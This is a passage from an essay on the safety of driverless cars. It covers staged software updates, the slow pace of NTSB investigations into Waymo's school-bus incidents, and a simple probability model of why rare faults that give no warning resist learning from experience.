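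Installing an update in stages is a reasonable compromise, because a serious new fault reaches only a few cars before somebody notices it. It works best for faults that occur often. If a fault appears once in a million miles and the first 100 cars drive a combined 20,000 miles a day, they have about a 25 per cent chance of encountering it in two weeks.

Outside investigators work more slowly than either. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months. By then the software it examined will probably be long out of use. The findings could still be valuable if they concern practices that outlast one version, such as how Waymo tests its releases or trains its remote assistants. Waymo has said it favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. That is reasonable, since the current procedure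 suits a part that a garage replaces once. But a recall also puts the defect, the dates and the company's explanation on public record, and without the December 2025 filing outsiders would know much less about why the cars drove on.

### Faults that give no warning

Learning from experience works best when a fault causes many near misses for each accident and somebody recognises them. Suppose a fault produces k near misses for every accident, and people recognise each near miss with probability q. Recognised warnings are then kq times as common as accidents, so the chance that at least one comes before the first accident is

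kq / (1 + kq).

If there are 50 near misses per accident and people have an even chance of recognising each, the chance that they recognise one before the first accident is 25/26, or 96 per cent. If they recognise only one near miss in 50, it falls to 50 per cent. Austin's school buses all had cameras that recorded illegal passes, so the chance of recognising a near miss was high, and the district could complain before any child was hurt. The 737 MAX had a near miss one day before its first crash, but nobody understood its significance in time.

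Recognising a warning helps only if somebody acts on it before a similar event causes an accident, the correction works, and future conditions resemble past ones. Aviation meets these requirements unusually well because aircraft designs change slowly, flight recorders usually survive crashes, and a directive applies to every aircraft of a type.

The method fails for a fault whose first appearance is a catastrophe, because k is then zero. It also works poorly when the remaining risk is spread over many rare faults. Suppose a driverless fleet has 100 different faults, each of which kills someone once in 20 billion miles. Together they cause one death every 200 million miles, about half the rate for human drivers. After a billion miles, five people have died, probably each from a different fault. If engineers correct all five faults, 95 remain, and the death rate falls by only 5 per cent. If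 the corrections introduce five new faults of the same kind, the rate does not fall.

Engineers can look for such faults before they kill anyone, as the FAA did when it corrupted bits in a simulated 737 MAX. The testers had a list of signals to corrupt and knew which movements of the tail would be dangerous. To test a network that interprets street scenes, someone first has to think of a scene it might misinterpret.
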